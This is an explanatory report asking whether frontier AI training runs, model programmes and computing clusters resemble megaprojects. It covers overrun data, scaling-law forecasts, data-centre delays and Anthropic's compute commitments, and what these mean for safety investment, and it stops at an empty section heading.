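# Frontier AI training runs as megaprojects, and what that means for safety investment

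## Training runs, computing clusters and megaprojects

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) carry it out in parallel over weeks or months. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had trained the model in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). There are already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

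A megaproject is a large, complex undertaking that conventionally costs a billion dollars or more. Typical examples are high-speed railways, nuclear power stations, space telescopes and fighter aircraft. Researchers study these projects because years pass between the decision to build and the first use, and most of the money cannot be recovered long before anyone knows whether the result works. Many megaprojects cost more and take longer than their planners promised, and some managers have made up lost time by cutting tests. AI developers now work with budgets of similar size, and if they have similar troubles, their safety investment could suffer. Safety investment here means the computing power ("compute"), staff, money and calendar time that developers spend on testing models, alignment research (how to make models behave as intended), monitoring and security.

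### How developers produce a model

A model programme is all the work that leads to one generation of models. Researchers first train many small models to compare methods and data mixtures, then test the promising ones at larger scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called such experiments essential before a lab commits to a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The same article says that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, perhaps because it lacked their improvements in method.

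Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of material. For Anthropic's 2026 models, this included public web pages, private datasets and text written by other models. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Serious safety work begins at this stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports how the company trained and tested them. It describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Post-training also teaches skills such as programming, so an outsider can hardly divide its cost between capability and safety.

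Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic tested the two models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, their skill at breaking into computer systems and their honesty, among other things. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. The company saves snapshots of a model during training, so some testing can begin early, but unless the report notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. Much of the evidence for a release decision therefore arrives at the end of the programme, when any earlier delays have already used up time in the schedule.

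A company's staff usually work with a model before customers do. This stage has its own risks because a model acting as an agent inside the company can reach the company's systems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review focused on alignment before wider internal use of a model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this review as an overlooked detail of the company's documentation.

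Release can take several forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two configurations. The general public got Fable 5, which has classifiers (smaller programs that detect requests in risky fields and hand them to a weaker model). Only vetted partners got Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had risen so sharply. Work also continues after release. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic had changed how one of the model's new safeguards behaved.

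### What the largest runs cost and how long they last

Published figures for "training cost" usually leave out much of the spending behind a model. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* counts only the electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up in the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes earlier experiments and the rest of the hardware's purchase price. For instance, a four-month run on a $4 billion cluster that lasts four years uses up a twelfth of the cluster's value, or about $330 million.

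By this kind of accounting, GPT-3 cost $2.1 million and GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $41 million, according to figures that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes from the database of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive run in that database had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the same range for the 2026 generation, based partly on a consultancy's estimates, and cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. An older study by Epoch AI found that the cost of final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a pace that would also take the largest past a billion dollars by 2027. Some well-known models cost less. Anthropic put the cost of training Claude Sonnet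 3.7 at a few tens of millions of dollars, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

The cost estimates are rough. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost probably lies well inside that range, but the high figure is nine times the low one, even for one of the better-documented runs. At the same rental prices, Astra would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day on 100,000 GPUs, though the real figure is probably higher because its chips are newer than the H100.

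The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, across the 38 large language models for which Epoch AI had durations. Developers have an economic reason to stop lengthening runs at some point. A developer who wants a model by a given date can start early with current chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts T years then achieves useful training proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve about threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August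 2025 to September 2029.

So even the longest sensible training run is short compared with the time it takes to build a railway or a power station. By the same arithmetic, delay makes the resulting model less valuable, because a run that finishes late produces a model built with ageing methods.

### How much of the spending goes to final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both are far smaller than OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million,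 each over a twelve-month period.

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the listing documents. For the final runs Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) behind each released model and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. The analysis drew utilisation, price and any undisclosed FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result varied. It also matched each spending period with models released about three months later, since companies pay for a model's development before they release it.

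These estimates have several weaknesses. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training total, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the research spending on them stays in the total. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers outside computing services but omits research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The article also gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs. OpenAI's total is based on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI reached $5 billion by guessing that a reported $1 billion of research compute was one year's share of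 a cost written off over two years.

Direct measurements from one much smaller project show a similar pattern. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model, and found that final runs accounted for between 0.9% and 15.5% of the total, depending on the component and training phase. Failed runs accounted for around a tenth of development compute.

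These shares cover a company's whole research effort for a year, including basic research and unreleased models, so they don't show the make-up of a single model programme. They still suggest that a cost overrun on a final run is easier to absorb than one on a bridge. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a final run that went 50% over budget would have added about 5% to the year's spending on research compute.

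Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chip fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. A training run on 40,000 to 100,000 of them in the middle of 2024 must have occupied a large part of what the company had for months, leaving customers and every other research team to share the rest. If final runs limit safety research, the cause is more likely this temporary shortage of chips than the annual budget.

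### Which of these is a megaproject?

The cluster, meaning the chips, buildings and power supply used for training runs, best fits the description of a megaproject. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs three to five billion dollars in capital and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The programme is the next best fit. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. That money paid for several models, but a single generation at the largest companies plausibly costs more than a billion dollars when salaries are included.

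| | Final training run | Model programme | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 | Plausibly over a billion dollars at the largest companies | Billions to tens of billions of dollars |
| Duration | Months | Longer than the run; no clear start, since experiments feed several generations | Years, across many runs |
| Reversibility | High: the developer can stop and keep the last snapshot | High during experiments, lower once the final run has begun | Low for buildings and power supply, higher for the use of the chips |
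| Reuse | Later models can start from the same base model | Methods, data and tests carry over | Other runs, customer traffic, other companies |

The comparison with a railway is weakest on reuse. A cluster with no training run to do can serve customers or be used by a competitor, whereas a half-finished tunnel has only one possible purpose. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their lasting commitment is a contract with a cloud provider, and how firmly it commits them depends on its terms.

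### The hypothesis as a chain

The worry about megaprojects and AI safety is that after a developer makes a large commitment, the cluster or the programme will run late or over budget. Managers under pressure to recover the time or money might then shorten evaluation or take resources from other safety work. The biggest commitments are in clusters, but evaluators work inside the programme, so a problem with a cluster affects their work only if it disrupts the programme. For example, a late cluster might delay pretraining while the release date stays fixed, leaving less time for evaluation.

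To show that large commitments lead to overruns, researchers would need estimates recorded and dated before the work began, which they could compare with the outcomes. They would also need to compare large projects with small ones, since small projects run late too. Outsiders have little evidence because, as Denain and Wu point out, companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute.

Finding out whether overruns produce pressure would require internal schedules, messages and staff testimony. A company that never announced a date can let it slip without anyone having to hurry. A rival's launch can also push a developer to release a model early even when its own run finished on time and on budget. The megaproject comparison would not explain that early release.

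Showing that pressure reduces safety work requires measuring the safety work itself, such as days of testing, chips, staff, and planned tests that never took place. Shorter testing is weak evidence on its own, since automation can fit the same tests into fewer days. Safety's share of the budget can also fall while absolute spending on it rises. Crowding out, in the strict sense, means that safety investment fell because another activity took the same limited resource, and proving it requires an estimate of what the safety teams would otherwise have had. The effect on safety work could even be positive, since the people who build the tests gain time when pretraining runs late and the release date moves with it.

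## Cost and schedule overruns in megaprojects and in training runs

Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford's business school, has assembled the largest set of records on how far big projects depart from their plans. He and his colleagues measure cost overrun, after adjusting for inflation, against the estimate decision-makers had when they approved the project. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Of these, 86% cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

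The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects. Of these, 91.5% went over budget, finished late or did both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of Flyvbjerg's 2023 book. A smaller share went over budget. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) found that 5,596 of the 11,011 projects with comparable cost records, or 51%, did so. Nearly half of those 11,011 are IT projects, and only about 41% of the IT projects exceeded their budgets, as Percival reports in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, a summary of a companion study. About 60% of the other projects did. In a separate dataset, Boston University researchers found that more than 60% of 662 energy projects exceeded their planned construction costs, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say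 US researchers* (2025).

There are fewer figures on delay. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, a blog post that quotes Flyvbjerg's book at length, gives an average schedule overrun of 65% for nuclear power stations. The James Webb Space Telescope took 19 years instead of 12. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

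Overruns vary enormously by type of project. The table shows ten of the 23 types in the 2026 dataset.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
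| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Some of these samples are small, and all include only projects with reliable written records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this selection makes the figures too low, since organisations that keep and share good records probably manage their projects better than most.

### Why extreme overruns matter more than the average

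Among the 245 large dams in *Big is Fragile* (2016), the average cost overrun was 96% but the median was 27%. One dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate, and those few dams pulled the average far above the median.

IT has an even more lopsided record. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared IT with 22 other project types and found that it had the fattest tail, meaning the highest propensity for extreme overruns. About 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over budget, which is near the middle of the range across project types, but Percival notes that those projects ran over by 453% on average. Since the average for all IT projects is 73%, the other 82% must have finished about 12% under budget on average. Managers who had only worked on projects in that majority would have little reason to expect a disaster.

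The study describes the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a fatter tail. For IT, α is 0.92, so about 53% of the tail projects that exceed any given ratio also exceed twice that ratio. For a group that includes solar and wind farms, α is 2.63, which would make the share 16%.

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. In practice, the sample average tends to climb as researchers add projects, because eventually a new one has a far larger overrun than the rest. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects, while the average for the 5,360 in the current data is 73%. Differences between the samples may explain part of that rise. The Olympic Games are a milder case. *Regression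 to the Tail* (2020) puts their α between 1.2 and 1.7, which is still low enough that past averages are a poor guide to the next Games.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) suggests that IT projects sometimes have extreme overruns because their components are linked. A fault in one component forces changes in others that depend on it. Most of these chains of changes soon end, but a few spread through much of the system. A computer simulation of this process produced extreme overruns, which shows that the mechanism could work but not that it caused the real ones. The 5,392 projects in the study also cost only about $10 million each on average, so applying the result to a billion-dollar AI programme is a long extrapolation.

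Extreme overruns are the main concern for safety work. A large AI company could absorb a modest overrun on a training run, but if a project cost five times its estimate, managers would have to find the money, chips or time elsewhere.

### Optimism bias and deliberate underestimation

Flyvbjerg gives two explanations for estimates that are too low. The first is optimism bias, an honest mistake in which planners expect the work to go as intended and give too little weight to what went wrong on earlier projects. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. The second is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners know roughly what the project will cost but deliberately report less, because the true figure might lose them the funding.

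Cost records alone can't distinguish optimism from deceit, because both produce estimates that are too low. The 2002 transport study ruled out mere imprecision, which would have made estimates too high about as often as too low. Its abstract calls lying the best explanation, though the article says it offers no final proof. The study argues that honest forecasters should have improved with experience, yet the underestimation persisted across historical periods. It also speculates that incentives may help explain why roads had the smallest overruns. Most US highway money reaches the states by formula, whereas promoters of rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote.

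Interviews provide more direct evidence. The planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to forecasters who had repeatedly revised their numbers until their superiors were satisfied. One had raised the passenger forecasts and lowered the cost estimates for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes a planner from a later set of interviews: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." These interviews prove that some planners mislead deliberately, but they don't show how many do.

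Overruns can also arise without bias or deceit. Suppose every estimate is honest and as likely to be too high as too low, and a government funds the projects that look cheapest. It will tend to pick projects whose costs the planners happened to underestimate. An AI company runs a similar risk when it chooses the training method with the best results in small experiments, since part of that method's lead is probably luck and will disappear in the large run.

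Both of Flyvbjerg's causes could plausibly operate inside an AI company. Researchers may be too optimistic about their own methods, and a team that competes with others for chips has a reason to understate how many it will need. Better data on past projects helps correct optimism, but a team that understates its needs on purpose will keep doing so until it faces some penalty for being wrong.

### The dispute over the baseline and the data

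Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 study's method and conclusions. They would measure overruns from the budget when the contract is signed, which usually gives a smaller figure because planners know more by then. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging the builder, while the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. According to *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013), the managers of two Danish crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, had made a similar objection in 1999. They wanted the overrun figures to exclude design changes that politicians had approved, for example to protect the environment.

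The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured overrun. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5% from the formal decision to build, with underruns about as common as overruns. Most of the increase came before construction started, and during construction most projects cost less than expected. In two case studies, the overrun was four to five times larger when the researchers measured it from the earlier point when politicians had informally decided to build.

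Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the sample was unrepresentative and too small, with 258 projects instead of the 383 they say it needed. The 2002 study had already acknowledged that its sample was probably unrepresentative, but stated that the true overruns were probably larger. The objection about size is weak, because 258 projects are enough to show that underestimates outnumber overestimates, and a larger sample collected in the same way would be no more representative.

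The critics cite an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which found that most projects came in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the institute assumed no early overrun on the 68% of projects for which it lacked early data. It also removed 56 outliers from a set of 542 projects, which is a serious flaw if extreme cases matter most. They add that an earlier study by Love himself found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract.

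Flyvbjerg's side has the stronger case on how common overruns are. The causes are harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in scope and the complexity of the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that these things happen but call bias the root cause, because planners underestimate them in project after project. That reasoning could cover almost any cause, since one can always say that planners allowed too little for whatever went wrong. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) claimed in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy comes from flaws in method. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because many of the organisations that supplied Flyvbjerg's records insisted on confidentiality.

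### What type of project is a training run?

In pretraining, the developer can decide in advance how many chips to use and for how long, so the cost is largely known and the uncertain part is how good the model will be. A railway's builders, by contrast, know the route and discover the cost as they go. A training run still exceeds its budget if faults slow it down, or if managers extend or repeat it because the model is worse than they expected.

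Scaling laws make disappointment less likely. They are formulas that researchers fit to many small, cheap runs and then use to forecast the loss of a much larger one. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a widely used version called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), and D is the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is for too little data. The forecaster estimates the five constants E, A, B, α and β from the small runs, then puts in the N and D of the planned run.

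*Predict before you train* (2026) tested such a law on models for particle physics. The researchers fitted it to runs of less than 10^19 FLOP and then trained five more models. The measured losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends forecasts from the final loss to the whole course of a run. A developer could use such forecasts to notice early that a run is going badly and save money by stopping it.

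Forecasts of loss aren't always this good. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. Its own results are more encouraging, if researchers tune the small runs rigorously. Even with a good forecast of loss, a developer can be wrong about what the model can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls as models grow. Across 66 tasks, a standard type of curve mispredicted accuracy by 3.56% on average, compared with 1.99% for a neural network built to predict it.

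#### Interruptions and checkpoints

Hardware faults are a more familiar cause of delay. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that a run on about 16,000 H100 chips stopped 466 times over 54 days of pretraining. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the system spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. After a fault, the run could resume from its latest checkpoint, or saved snapshot.

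Those figures are for an older generation of chips and a much smaller cluster than the largest of 2026. If each chip failed as often as in Meta's run, 100,000 of them would produce a failure about every half-hour. Each failure wastes, on average, half the interval between checkpoints plus the time needed to restart. If the system saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and takes five minutes to restart, that is ten minutes per failure. The share of the run wasted would rise from about 5% with a failure every three hours to a third with one every half-hour. Developers therefore have to make recovery faster as their clusters grow. A new type of chip adds risk because nobody knows how often it will fail at full scale.

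#### Repetition

A cluster consists of many thousands of nearly identical units, and in Flyvbjerg's data, projects built from repeated units tend to have low overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues classify solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines as "modular natives", meaning that builders assemble them from standard blocks. The 612 projects of these types had an average overrun of 12%, compared with 54% for all other projects.

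This comparison has two problems. The researchers chose the four project types with the lowest overruns in their own table, which guaranteed a gap. IT projects also make up about half of the other group, and without them that group's average overrun falls to about 34%.

A training run may not count as modular under the definition Flyvbjerg and colleagues use, which requires the blocks to be largely independent of one another. A solar farm keeps working when one panel breaks, but one broken GPU could halt the whole Llama 3 run. The chips in a training run depend on each other like the components of an IT system, although checkpoints limit how much work a single fault can destroy.

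#### New methods and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the success rate R as an S-shaped function of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable.

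The ceiling is the most useful number for planning a training run and the hardest to estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually flattens only at levels of compute that most researchers can't afford. Before that point, quite different ceilings can fit the same results. The paper also tests a simpler law in which success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Its forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. A forecast that reaches only twice the compute is of little use to a company that wants to spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning as last time. The straight line also has no ceiling, so it can't be used to predict when extra training will stop helping.

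Pretraining with proven methods on familiar chips therefore probably belongs among the project types with low overruns. Its short duration also helps, because in the public IT projects that Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied, each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. A whole model programme is more like an IT project, because it combines untested methods with custom software, and a change in one part can force changes elsewhere.

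The choice of baseline matters as much for training runs as it does for Dutch roads. Measuring from the start of the final run leaves out the months of failed experiments before it. Nobody can test these comparisons properly yet because there are no published estimates.

### Overruns and delays at data centres

Data centres are construction projects, so the comparison with other megaprojects is more direct. In 2025 the developer Related Digital announced a campus for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, with an estimated cost of $7 billion. By April 2026 the estimate was $16 billion (Tolomia, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, 2026), an increase of 129%, which is slightly more than the average overrun for nuclear power stations.

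However, the two numbers may cover different things, since the $7 billion was an early estimate and the $16 billion is the total financing. The developer didn't respond to questions about the difference. General inflation in building costs can explain only a small part of it, since the property firm JLL forecast that costs per megawatt would rise 6% in 2026. Electrical equipment has become much more expensive, with the price of power transformers up 77% since 2019. The average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025.

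Outsiders can observe delays more easily than costs. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Financial Times report, describes an analysis of satellite images by the company SynMax. SynMax judged that 40% of AI data-centre sites might finish late, with major projects missing their dates by more than three months. One of these projects is a ten-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, workers had cleared land for six buildings, but only one plot showed signs of construction. OpenAI and Oracle said the work was on schedule. Satellite images are good evidence of how much stands on a site, but they can't show equipment that a builder has ordered or is assembling elsewhere.

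Sightline Climate, a data firm, said that up to half of the data-centre projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. As much as 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late. That is stronger evidence than the 2026 forecast because it counts delays that had already happened.

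Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject the "half" figure as it spread through the press. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre forecasts and so competes with Sightline. They argue that Sightline tracked mainly large, publicly announced projects and missed much of the capacity already under construction, and that many of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months.

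These objections don't refute the SynMax estimate, which draws on images of construction sites as well as public statements and permits, but they revive the dispute over baselines. Many projects are late if the baseline is set at the announcement, but far fewer are if it is set once the developer has land, power and permits. Some announcements also look like the deliberate underestimation that Wachs described. SemiAnalysis says new developers often promise huge campuses on short timetables to win publicity. One company announced a 400-megawatt campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while still looking for development partners.

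The same article describes serious delays at real projects, including one in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50 megawatts within four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building. SemiAnalysis estimates that the work took 10 or 11 months, well over twice the plan, but still calls that very fast for the industry. A large percentage overrun can therefore be due more to an unrealistic schedule than to slow construction.

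In New Mexico, by contrast, the obstacle was outside the builders' control. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus there would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. The campus needs a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to receive its first power in 2029.

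## Compute commitments and the cost of waiting

AI developers sign contracts for computing capacity years before they use it, and they owe most of the money whether or not a particular training run goes ahead. The most detailed public record of such contracts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic left the total blank in that first version, so journalists and commentators added up the individual contracts and got different answers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of at least $542 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reaches as much as $750 billion by including chip leases, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then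 published its own figure of $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and at that rate the company would need more than 13 years to take in the full amount.

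### What Anthropic owes

The firmest commitments are minimum-purchase contracts with three cloud providers. Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The table combines the amounts in the November amendment with the exit terms in the October version (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

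| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft does the same, though Anthropic can cancel capacity that never arrives |
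| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others (extra chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, pricing and other conditions |

Sean points out that the cloud providers collect this money only as they deliver the capacity. If a provider's data centre opens late, Anthropic has less compute than it planned for, but it doesn't pay for the missing capacity until it arrives. Much of the direct cost of a construction delay therefore falls on the provider.

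Anthropic is also leasing dedicated equipment and sites under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic pays rent. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's AI chips (TPUs) through the chip company Broadcom. The two figures may not cover the same leases.

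Debt pays for much of this equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of borrowing behind Anthropic's leased chips and data centres, including about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Broadcom has agreed, under certain conditions, to support much of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders arranged much of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were betting on future growth.

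None of these contracts is tied to a particular model. If Anthropic cancelled a training run, it would still owe the cloud providers the same minimum payments.

### Why developers commit so early

Large clusters take years to prepare. Epoch AI has estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to build a cluster and being able to use it. Anthropic has already agreed to buy chips for delivery as late as 2031. Even the longest sensible training run lasts less than a year, so those chips will train models that nobody has designed yet, and the company agreed to buy them long before anyone could test whether those models would be safe.

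It also made the decision without knowing how much customers would spend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes. If the company orders too little capacity, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, its revenue may not cover the bill. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

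In a more direct warning from the prospectus, quoted by Kahn, Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It expects its growth rate to fall over time. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business, a little over 1% of what Anthropic has since committed to its suppliers.

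So far this arrangement has worked in Anthropic's favour. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. If revenue fell, these fixed costs would take up a growing share of it. Builders of railways and toll roads run a similar risk when they borrow against traffic forecasts. A wrong revenue forecast could hurt Anthropic more than a cost overrun on any one data centre.

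Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Even without any revenue, that would cover about two years of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months, though Anthropic also has staff and other costs to pay.

### How developers can undo their commitments

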